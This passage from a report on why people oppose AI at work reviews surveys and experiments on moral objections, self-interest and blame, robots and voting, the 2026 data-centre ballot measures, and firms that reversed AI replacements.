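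The jobs that the public wants to protect tend to pay more and are disproportionately held by white people and women. People probably want to protect these jobs because they care about the service and want a human to provide it. Sympathy for the workers is an unlikely explanation, since people tend to see well-off workers as less in need of help.

### Opponents whom better results would not persuade

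In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, de Mello and colleagues put more weight on principle. They began with 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. The headlines treated AI as a moral issue at least as much as genetically modified food and vaccines, and this treatment increased most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines show how journalists write, which may differ from what their readers think.

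De Mello and colleagues therefore also surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports this pattern for art, companions and legal tools, which suggests that chatbots were an exception.

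It is easy to tell a pollster that no evidence could change your mind, so the researchers also looked at behaviour. Some of the same people later did a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. For some, this was more than 18 months after the survey. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42 percent less. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone more opposed than five out of six people.

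The summary on Marginal Revolution goes further, saying that when an opponent of AI gives several reasons in turn and each proves weak, "You're watching someone feel." That may be true of some people, but it can also be reasonable not to be swayed by AI's benefits. If a company trained a model on an illustrator's pictures without her permission, she has no reason to drop her complaint when the model turns out to be safe and useful.

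### How both findings can be true

Friis and Riley count occupations, while de Mello and colleagues look at the people who oppose AI. Suppose 100 people consider whether to automate a certain job. 48 are in favour, 22 are against because the machine isn't good enough yet, and 30 are against on principle and say that nothing would change their minds. Automation lacks a majority, and 58 percent of its 52 opponents object on principle. If the machine then improves and the 22 switch sides, support rises from 48 to 70 percent, although none of the principled opponents has changed their mind.

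The two studies also asked about different things. De Mello and colleagues asked about art, legal advice and companionship, which resemble the work of artists, judges and therapists that Friis and Riley found to be protected. They might have found fewer opponents who would not change their minds if they had asked about routine work such as filing.

Friis and Riley found that moral objections vary greatly from job to job, whereas de Mello and colleagues found that a single general attitude best explained people's moral reactions to all four uses. These findings are compatible because the first is about differences between jobs and the second is about differences between people. Nearly everyone could object more to a robot priest than to a robot file clerk, even if some people object to both more than others do.

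If this account is right, opposition to automating a particular job should shrink as AI improves, but the remaining opponents will be the most determined. Even some people who say "never" might accept AI if it were good enough. In May 2026, Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment with about 1,500 Americans to measure how much better AI would have to be before participants accepted it in roles such as judge (*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

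### Self-interest and concern for other people

A common theory in political science is that workers respond to automation as they would to any other threat to their income. In this theory, contact with the technology makes workers fear for their jobs, and that fear makes them want more help from the government.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested the second step in three experiments. She told people about the threat that automation posed to jobs and then asked what policies they wanted. She concluded that the information did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for technological change (Berkman Klein Center, *No rage against machines*, 2019). *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), which reviews her work, reports that the information did change participants' beliefs about the risk.

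Other experiments did find an effect on policy views. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a Naked Capitalism column on one of them, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Planning to join is much easier than joining, but the result suggests that fear can help unions recruit. In Spain, by contrast, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people who worried about technology wanted the government to slow it down but showed little extra demand for compensation.

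These studies asked about different policies, which could explain some of the disagreement. A worker who sees no point in retraining may still want slower change or a tax on those who gain from AI.

An average can also stay the same when people's views change in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation was likely to affect work. The information made them less worried, but it shifted the policies they wanted in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs. Zhang's result could therefore mean that nobody changed their mind or that the changes cancelled out.

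Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of direct experience with AI instead of information about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, although only 30 percent used it every week. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult document. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

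People who used ChatGPT in the experiment were no more afraid than the others of losing their job to a machine, but they supported government-funded training more and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to benefit themselves but foresaw trouble for others. That would mean their views shifted out of concern for society rather than self-interest, although the experiment did not test motives directly.

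Self-interest may still have affected some participants. Among people without a degree, 6 percent of the group without ChatGPT and 14 percent of the group with it expected to lose their job to someone better with technology. Among graduates, the shares were 11 and 8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Subgroup results in a sample this size can easily mislead, but this one makes sense, because the main danger to someone whose job AI only augments may be a colleague who uses the tool better.

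Surveys have generally found that people's exposure to AI at work poorly predicts their opinions of it. Pew Research Center (2023) reported that Americans in the industries most exposed to AI were less concerned than others about its effect on them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found that occupation also poorly predicted support for regulation.

Self-interest can include more than money. *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs's November 2026 study of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs. About a quarter worked mainly for pay, and the rest mainly for purpose, the company of others or status. One worker in five would not quit even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

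Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. The link was strongest among those who worked for reasons besides pay. If they are angry about losing the work itself, compensation may not reduce their anger much. But the finding is a correlation, and gloomy people may expect the worst of both AI and politicians. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

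On this evidence, people respond at least as much to what AI might do to others as to what it might do to them. But most of the experiments took place before many people had lost their jobs to AI. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* says that perceived risk may rise as companies use AI more widely, and quotes Haslberger's reminder that "self-interest is a powerful motivation".

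### Losing a job to a person or to a machine

In experiments in Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni's *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), people preferred that other workers be replaced by humans but would rather lose their own job to a robot. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Some judged the choice as outsiders, while others imagined that they were about to lose their own job. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions, so the reversal is very likely due to the change of viewpoint and not to differences between the groups.

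Losing a job to a robot hurts people's self-worth less than losing it to another person, because they compare themselves less with machines, but it makes them more worried about their future income. According to Rotterdam School of Management, people realise that a robot's advantage over them may be permanent, whereas a worker who loses out to a colleague can hope to catch up. The damage to self-worth matters more to people when they imagine their own dismissal than when they think about somebody else's, which doesn't affect them.

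TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports similar reactions among people who had recently lost a job. It also reports a finding relevant to augmentation: losing a job to another person hurt people's self-worth less if that person relied on technology such as AI. A translator may therefore feel less humiliated if the firm keeps a colleague with better software than if it keeps a better linguist.

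The preference for robots also appeared among people facing a more realistic threat. Big Think describes a survey of 296 manufacturing workers in which a third expected technology to replace them soon, and they still preferred robots to human replacements.

These findings don't show that workers accept automation, because participants chose between two ways of losing a job and had no option to keep it. The experiments are also from 2019, when people probably pictured factory machines. If the explanation is right, the preference for being replaced by a machine should weaken as AI gets better at things people take pride in, which the mathematicians' reactions also suggest.

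Outsiders' preference for seeing workers replaced by other people rather than by software may help explain why public backlash can extend well beyond those losing work. Someone watching a firm replace its staff with software sees only that the work no longer employs anybody, and doesn't feel the displaced worker's relief at not losing out to a human rival.

### Whom people blame

Workers who lose out to machines may direct their anger at imports or foreign workers instead. These are easier to identify than machines, which have no nationality and often arrive gradually. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) notes that people often blame trade and immigration for destroying American jobs, even though automation is the larger threat.

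Some researchers think that opponents of globalisation are mostly people who lose money by it, while others think that prejudice and political messages matter more than income. *Misattributed blame* combines the two views and argues that opponents often have real economic grievances but blame the wrong cause, so they demand policies that do little for them. For instance, a tariff will not bring back a job that a robot now does in a domestic factory.

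Zhang also tested whether people blame foreigners for job losses because they do not know about the effects of automation. She gave people evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs, but in all three experiments they remained just as opposed to trade and immigration. So ignorance is probably not the main reason for the misplaced blame. People may dislike immigration for reasons unrelated to work, or a short text may be too weak to undo years of political argument.

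Zhang compared machines with trade and immigration, and did not test whether people blame the employer who buys the machine or the company that makes it. Those two targets matter more for AI because few of the Americans who lost work to industrial robots could have named the manufacturer, while AI comes from a handful of famous companies, and the head of one has publicly predicted large job losses. Misplaced blame may be less common with AI than with robots. People could also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, especially when their employer gives AI as the reason.

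### Whether using AI softens people's views

The British experiment is the best evidence that using AI improves people's views of it. People who had used ChatGPT for the three tasks were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like them or in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Since all the participants already had an account, the effect on beginners might be larger.

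Experience with AI outside the laboratory does not always reassure people. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, compared heavy and light users of AI among workers and concluded that "Familiarity does not breed comfort but brings the matter home". Heavy use had not reassured the graduates in the Reuters/Ipsos poll either. Mun and colleagues found that people who knew more about the ethics of AI were less willing to accept it.

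Such comparisons can mislead in either direction. Heavy users may seem favourable to AI simply because people with strong moral objections avoid it. They may instead seem worried because people in the most exposed jobs often have to use AI, and their jobs really are at greater risk. The British experiment avoids both problems by choosing at random who used the tool.

However, the experiment's survey took only about half an hour, and the ChatGPT of 2023 could help with an email but not do a week's work alone. Getting help with three small tasks is augmentation. Watching an agent finish a project that used to occupy a whole team is closer to automation, and may lead people to a different conclusion. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the agents of 2026.

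### Trust in companies and governments

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in technology companies were slightly more likely to support AI regulation than people with low trust. Trust in government made no clear difference. Whether people thought AI was risky mattered far more than either kind of trust.

Trust in companies may be correlated with support for regulation because some people trust companies to obey the rules and so expect regulation to work. People who trust nobody may see little point in passing rules. This is only a guess, since the survey had no question about reasons.

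*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political leaning and on opinions of the European Union's planned AI law, which was not yet in force. The paper also cites research from southern Europe and Latin America that found fear of losing jobs to AI was particularly strong where trust was low and people felt the technology was being imposed on them. That is plausible, but countries with low trust often have weak job markets, which would also make people afraid of losing their jobs.

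Trust in a tool is different from trust in its maker, and people can use a tool without trusting it, as many programmers do.

### Which causes have the best evidence

The list below ranks causes by how confident one can be that each affects people's views, not by how much of the backlash each explains.

1. How well the machine works. The change in answers was large and covered hundreds of occupations, and it did not occur for the jobs that people wanted to protect on principle.
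2. Whether a person or a machine takes the job. Random assignment and repeated studies make this better controlled than the survey by Friis and Riley, but it concerns a narrow choice between two bad outcomes.
3. Moral conviction. It predicted behaviour many months later, but no experiment has changed people's convictions to see what follows, and it applies to a minority.
4. Using AI. One good experiment found that it softens views, but the tools were from 2023 and some later surveys suggest the reverse.
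5. Concern for society. It fits the British experiment and much of the polling, though nobody has isolated it from other motives.
6. Fear for one's own job. The experiments disagree about whether it changes the policies people want, and occupation predicts little.
7. Blame. There is good evidence that facts about automation do not reduce hostility to trade and immigration, but very little about whom people blame for jobs lost to AI.
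8. Trust in companies and governments. The evidence consists of correlations, and the clearest of them runs against what most people would expect.

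## Whether opposition changes what happens

People can dislike AI for any of these reasons and still fail to change what companies and governments do with it. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* predicts that they will fail. Its first example is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who condemned the printing press in an appeal to the ruler of Venice in the early 1470s. De Strata complained that printers sold indecent books cheaply and that they were taking writers' living. The ruler ignored him, and the Luddites lost too. The argument from such cases has four steps:

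1. A new technology benefits many more people than it harms.
2. The people it benefits gain enough to ignore the protests of the people it harms.
3. Hardly any group of workers has blocked a technology for good.
4. So economic opposition to AI will probably fail as well.

Legal AI, for instance, will leave junior lawyers with fewer openings, but most people will just pay lower legal fees.

### Whether most people gain this time

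Transformer points out that there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, at a time when textiles employed as many as a million people. But breaking machines carried the risk of hanging, so the number who did it is a poor measure of how many lost income. Far more people reportedly signed the weavers' petition for help.

The balance of winners and losers also changes when AI takes over many occupations rather than one. Suppose it takes over ten, each with 5 percent of the workforce. Each displaced group is heavily outnumbered by the other 95 percent, who get a cheaper service. But together the ten groups make up half the workforce, and cheaper services do little to make up for a lost salary. If the losses come one occupation at a time, each group may campaign alone and lose, but if they come close together, the displaced workers and their families could be a majority of voters.

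Transformer concedes that the occupations exposed to AI make up a far larger share of the population than scribes or croppers did, and that their members have outsized influence on politics and the media. Most Luddites could not vote, and Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to. But influence doesn't guarantee success, since mathematicians had prestige and could not stop OpenAI from solving mathematical problems.

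The claim that winners ignore losers doesn't fit recent polling well. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, more Americans said AI was good for them personally than said it was good for society. The gap means that at least 8 percent, a small group, thought they gained from AI but did not think society did.

### Technologies that opponents stopped or delayed

Opponents have stopped some technologies in some countries. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 voters rejected it by 50.5 percent to 49.5, and it never produced electricity. Italy closed its last reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. In the United States, opposition made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but campaigners were only partly responsible for the many cancelled orders, because demand for electricity also grew less than utilities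 had expected. France went ahead with nuclear power and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it.

Campaigners against genetically modified food were almost as successful in Europe. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 it has let each country ban their cultivation, and most have done so in all or part of their territory. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya, and farmers elsewhere grow modified crops on about 200 million hectares.

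Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, examined several such disputes in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and to tax yellow margarine much more heavily from 1902. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, but Wisconsin, a dairy state, banned yellow margarine until 1967. By then Americans were eating more margarine than butter. Juma also discusses printing in the Ottoman Empire, where the first Muslim-run press opened in the 1720s, some 250 years after de Strata's complaint in Venice. Historians disagree about whether sultans had banned printing and whether scribes contributed much to the delay.

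Juma argued that people resist the losses a technology brings more than its novelty. He thought they resist most when they expect a few people to get the benefits and everyone to bear the risks.

These cases don't disprove Transformer's claim about workers, because residents, environmentalists and consumers led the campaigns against reactors and modified crops, and the dairy farmers eventually lost. An occupation can rarely keep a machine out for good by itself. But residents and consumers also oppose AI, so the history of scribes and weavers is too narrow a guide to what they and workers might achieve together.

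Famous failures of opposition are also a biased sample. People retell stories about opponents who look foolish because a technology spread everywhere, but a technology that opponents stopped leaves little to remind anyone of it. Suppose 100 technologies met fierce opposition and opponents stopped 30. If popular histories mention 20 of the 70 that spread but only 2 of the 30 that did not, readers will think opponents win one time in eleven rather than nearly one in three. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a full list from which to calculate the real ones. Frey and colleagues give some reason to think the bias matters. They write that rulers before the Industrial Revolution frequently banned labour-saving technology for fear of unrest, and that Britain's government was the first to act consistently against people who tried to hinder machines. The Luddites lost partly because that government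 chose to send troops.

Whether opposition "failed" also depends on what counts as success:

| Technology | Main opponents | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Austria | Residents and environmentalists | Stopped it |
| Modified crops in the European Union | Consumers and environmentalists | Stopped most cultivation, but not imports |
| Yellow margarine in the United States | Dairy farmers | Delayed its spread for decades |
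| Cargo machinery on the Pacific coast | Dockworkers | Got a share of the gains |

A 20-year delay can protect a 45-year-old worker until retirement, so a campaign that only delays a machine may give its members everything they wanted. The delay may harm other people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that pollution from the coal Germany burned in place of nuclear power killed about 1,100 people a year.

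AI as a whole would be harder to stop than nuclear power. A reactor needs a site and a permit, and a country that refuses reactors can burn gas instead. If a country bans AI models, companies there can still reach models hosted abroad over the internet, and more than a billion people already use AI models. But the data centres that run the models need electricity and, like reactors, land and permits.

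### Robots and votes

Workers who can't keep machines out of their workplaces can still vote against the people in power. Frey and colleagues tested whether industrial robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They estimated the exposure of 722 local labour markets to new robots from 2011 to 2015, using local employment in each industry and the growth of robot use in that industry. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

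Republicans gained more where exposure had risen more. In the simplest comparison, they gained 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. But these counties also differed in education, ethnicity and industry. The gap falls to about 0.4 points when the analysis adjusts for such differences and compares counties only within the same state. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of about 0.9 points, based on each area's mix of industries in 1980, which recent local troubles could not have affected.

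From this estimate they calculate that if exposure had been 95 percent lower, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. The calculation is fragile because it has Clinton winning Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote. With the 0.4-point estimate, she gains only Michigan, and Trump still wins with 290 electoral votes. American robots were also concentrated in car factories, so the study may attribute to robots some effects of other troubles in car-making towns. The study is reasonable evidence that robots helped Trump a little, but only weak evidence that he won because of them.

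County results also can't show which people changed their vote. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily a machine could do that job, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. They used the earlier job market because automation affects which jobs people have now. A man who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van, for example, would look unaffected if judged by his current job.

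People more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. The link remained when the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. An earlier version of the study, by Anelli and colleagues, found that these people also had a worse view of the economy and were less satisfied with democracy. The researchers describe automation as one cause among many. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects that these voters turned to the right partly because unions had declined.

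These votes probably did little to slow automation. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, and promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs. European radical-right parties do not oppose AI at work either. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to help classify 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and found that the radical right mostly sided with conservatives and liberals in promoting AI, while the radical left most clearly favoured restricting it.

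Politicians mentioned AI's effect on work in fewer than one speech in 100. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 percent were for investment and adoption, 21.8 percent for regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent for training and 2.3 percent for compensation. The laws they pass may differ from their speeches, and parties may change their position if job losses grow. But if office workers displaced by AI vote as exposed factory workers did, they could help elect parties that want more AI.

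### AI in the American elections of 2026

Candidates in the November 2026 midterm elections talked about AI mainly by attacking data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals until the legislature could act. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) cites a count of 136 federal and governors' races with paid advertisements about holding technology companies to account, though the group that made the count is run by former Democratic staff.

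Candidates who win after such a campaign may have won for other reasons. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares surveys that differ widely on how much the issue matters to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90 percent said the same of each of two other issues, government corruption and the cost of living. In a TrueDot survey paid for by OpenAI, only 3 percent named data centres as the most important issue.

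TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the disagreement. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Many people report that an issue influenced them when the question assumes that it did.

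Local results are mixed as well. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of this swing by a group called Humans First. But Republicans did badly in much of the country, so these counties should be compared with similar ones that had no projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) links to reporting that found a mixed effect in rural counties. *How did data center skepticism impact elections in southeastern Wyoming?* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that in a part of the state where companies are building many data centres, candidates who took a hard line against them often lost to moderates in August. Heatmap News concludes that the issue probably did not flip many votes, which is the best reading of this evidence.

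Opposition can change policy without changing how people vote, provided politicians fear that it will. Before the election, Abbott endorsed an audit of data-centre development. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centres but ordered new restrictions after his opponent called him too friendly to technology firms (Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*).

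### The ballot measures on data centres

Many Americans could also vote directly on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November. Ohio had 21 of them, and the side that wanted restrictions won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Lundry, who ran a website tracking the results, counted 47 measures, with the same single exception.

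About three-quarters of Harwood's 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres, so the result was not exactly a vote for one. Across all 47 measures, support for restrictions was highest in votes on a particular project, where it averaged 79 percent, compared with 51 percent in votes on general planning procedures. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn permission for a development that had reportedly already fallen through.

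Restrictions on data centres won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters supported them, but in Lundry's count 77 percent is the result in the median town. Neither figure measures national opinion, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and the votes took place largely where opponents had already organised. Still, 76 percent of voters in NBC's national exit poll opposed a data centre in their own community, and ABC News reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones anywhere in the country.

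Little of this opposition seems to be about jobs. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23 percent said higher electricity bills, 15 percent harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. Even if everyone who mentioned harm from AI meant lost jobs, people worried about electricity and water outnumbered them more than three to one. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but independent sources support it. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a local data centre to raise their electricity bill. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills almost every time he knocked on a door. Trapnell adds land use and the noise of cooling systems and generators, and Betz (2026) mentions local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

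Some people who fear for their jobs may have voted against a data centre because they couldn't vote against AI at work, but the measures would have passed easily without their votes.

### Blocked and delayed projects

Opponents have also stopped projects without a referendum. Data Center Watch, a project of the research company 10a Labs, counts cases in which local opposition blocked or delayed a data centre. It sells detailed versions of its reports, so it gains if developers take local opposition seriously. The table combines Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the second-quarter figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and a separate count by Relae that McLaren reports.

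| Period in 2026 | Source of count | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The totals do not show that opposition weakened during the year, because Relae left out delays. It counted 16 cancellations, more than twice the seven it had counted a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Some headlines do not distinguish delayed projects from stopped ones. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) describes the whole second-quarter figure as blocked, although that figure includes projects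 that may still go ahead.

Governments have begun to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives examples from Alaska to Florida and links to New York's announcement of the first statewide halt on new large data centres. Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide ban. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 percent to 14, stopping at least one project almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

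So far, opposition to data centres has moved and delayed construction more than it has reduced it. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record in July 2026, and a company that one town turns away can try another. A resident of Monterey Park can still lose a job to an AI model that runs in Virginia. Opposition would protect jobs only if it made computing scarce enough to raise the price of AI, which would probably require restrictions in several large states. Texas could be an important test. Hinojosa's proposed pause there could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centres, according to an estimate cited by Heatmap News.

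### Paying people to accept data centres

Data centre developers could try to win residents over by giving them a share of the gains, as employers did with the Pacific dockworkers. In October 2026 Trump urged companies to pay communities a "dividend". Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports a survey that asked 2,500 registered voters how large a one-time cash payment they would want in return for a data centre nearby. Most said no amount would be enough. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000.

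Some residents have reacted to real offers of money much as survey respondents did to hypothetical ones, which are easier to refuse. When a developer proposed payments of $10,000 each in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, residents compared them to a bribe. Residents who get an offer from a developer have no such role in the decision as the dockworkers had through their union, which negotiated the terms and could enforce them. In TrueDot's survey, more people said their vote was affected by politicians who don't listen (28 percent) than by data centres (23 percent).

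Taxes can also change who gains from data centres. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion. Ending it would let companies keep building but give the public more of the proceeds.

AI companies have noticed the hostility. In August, Sam Altman admitted that "people hate data centers — right now, at least" (Tangermann, 2026, *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*).

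### Companies that reversed a replacement

A company can also bring people back after replacing them with AI. The best-known cases are from 2023 to 2025, and more of them were due to poor results than to public anger.

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The company kept the assistant, which continued to handle most enquiries.

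Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an automated voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the national workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing and managers were offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank admitted its mistake, apologised and let the workers stay. The union's argument depended on the system's poor results, but without a union the 45 workers might have lost their jobs before anyone checked the bank's figures.

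Withdrawing a faulty AI system doesn't always restore the jobs it was meant to replace. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its telephone helpline soon after the staff voted to form a union, and planned to send people to a chatbot instead. It withdrew the chatbot when users reported that it had given them dieting advice, but did not reopen the helpline.

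When customers objected on principle, companies mostly made only inexpensive changes. The language-learning company Duolingo said in April 2025 that it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users threatened to delete the app. The chief executive softened his language but kept the plan, and by June the app had about 40 percent more daily users than a year earlier. Growth had slowed, so the anger may have driven away some customers, but not enough for Duolingo to change its policy. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas advertisement within days of online mockery. McDonald's had to give up only one advertisement, while Duolingo would have had to keep paying its contractors.

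These are only the cases that reached the news, so they do not show how often companies change their minds. They also involve much weaker AI than companies could buy in late 2026. If Commonwealth Bank's voice system had worked as promised, the union would have had no mistake to expose, though it could still have bargained over notice and redundancy pay.
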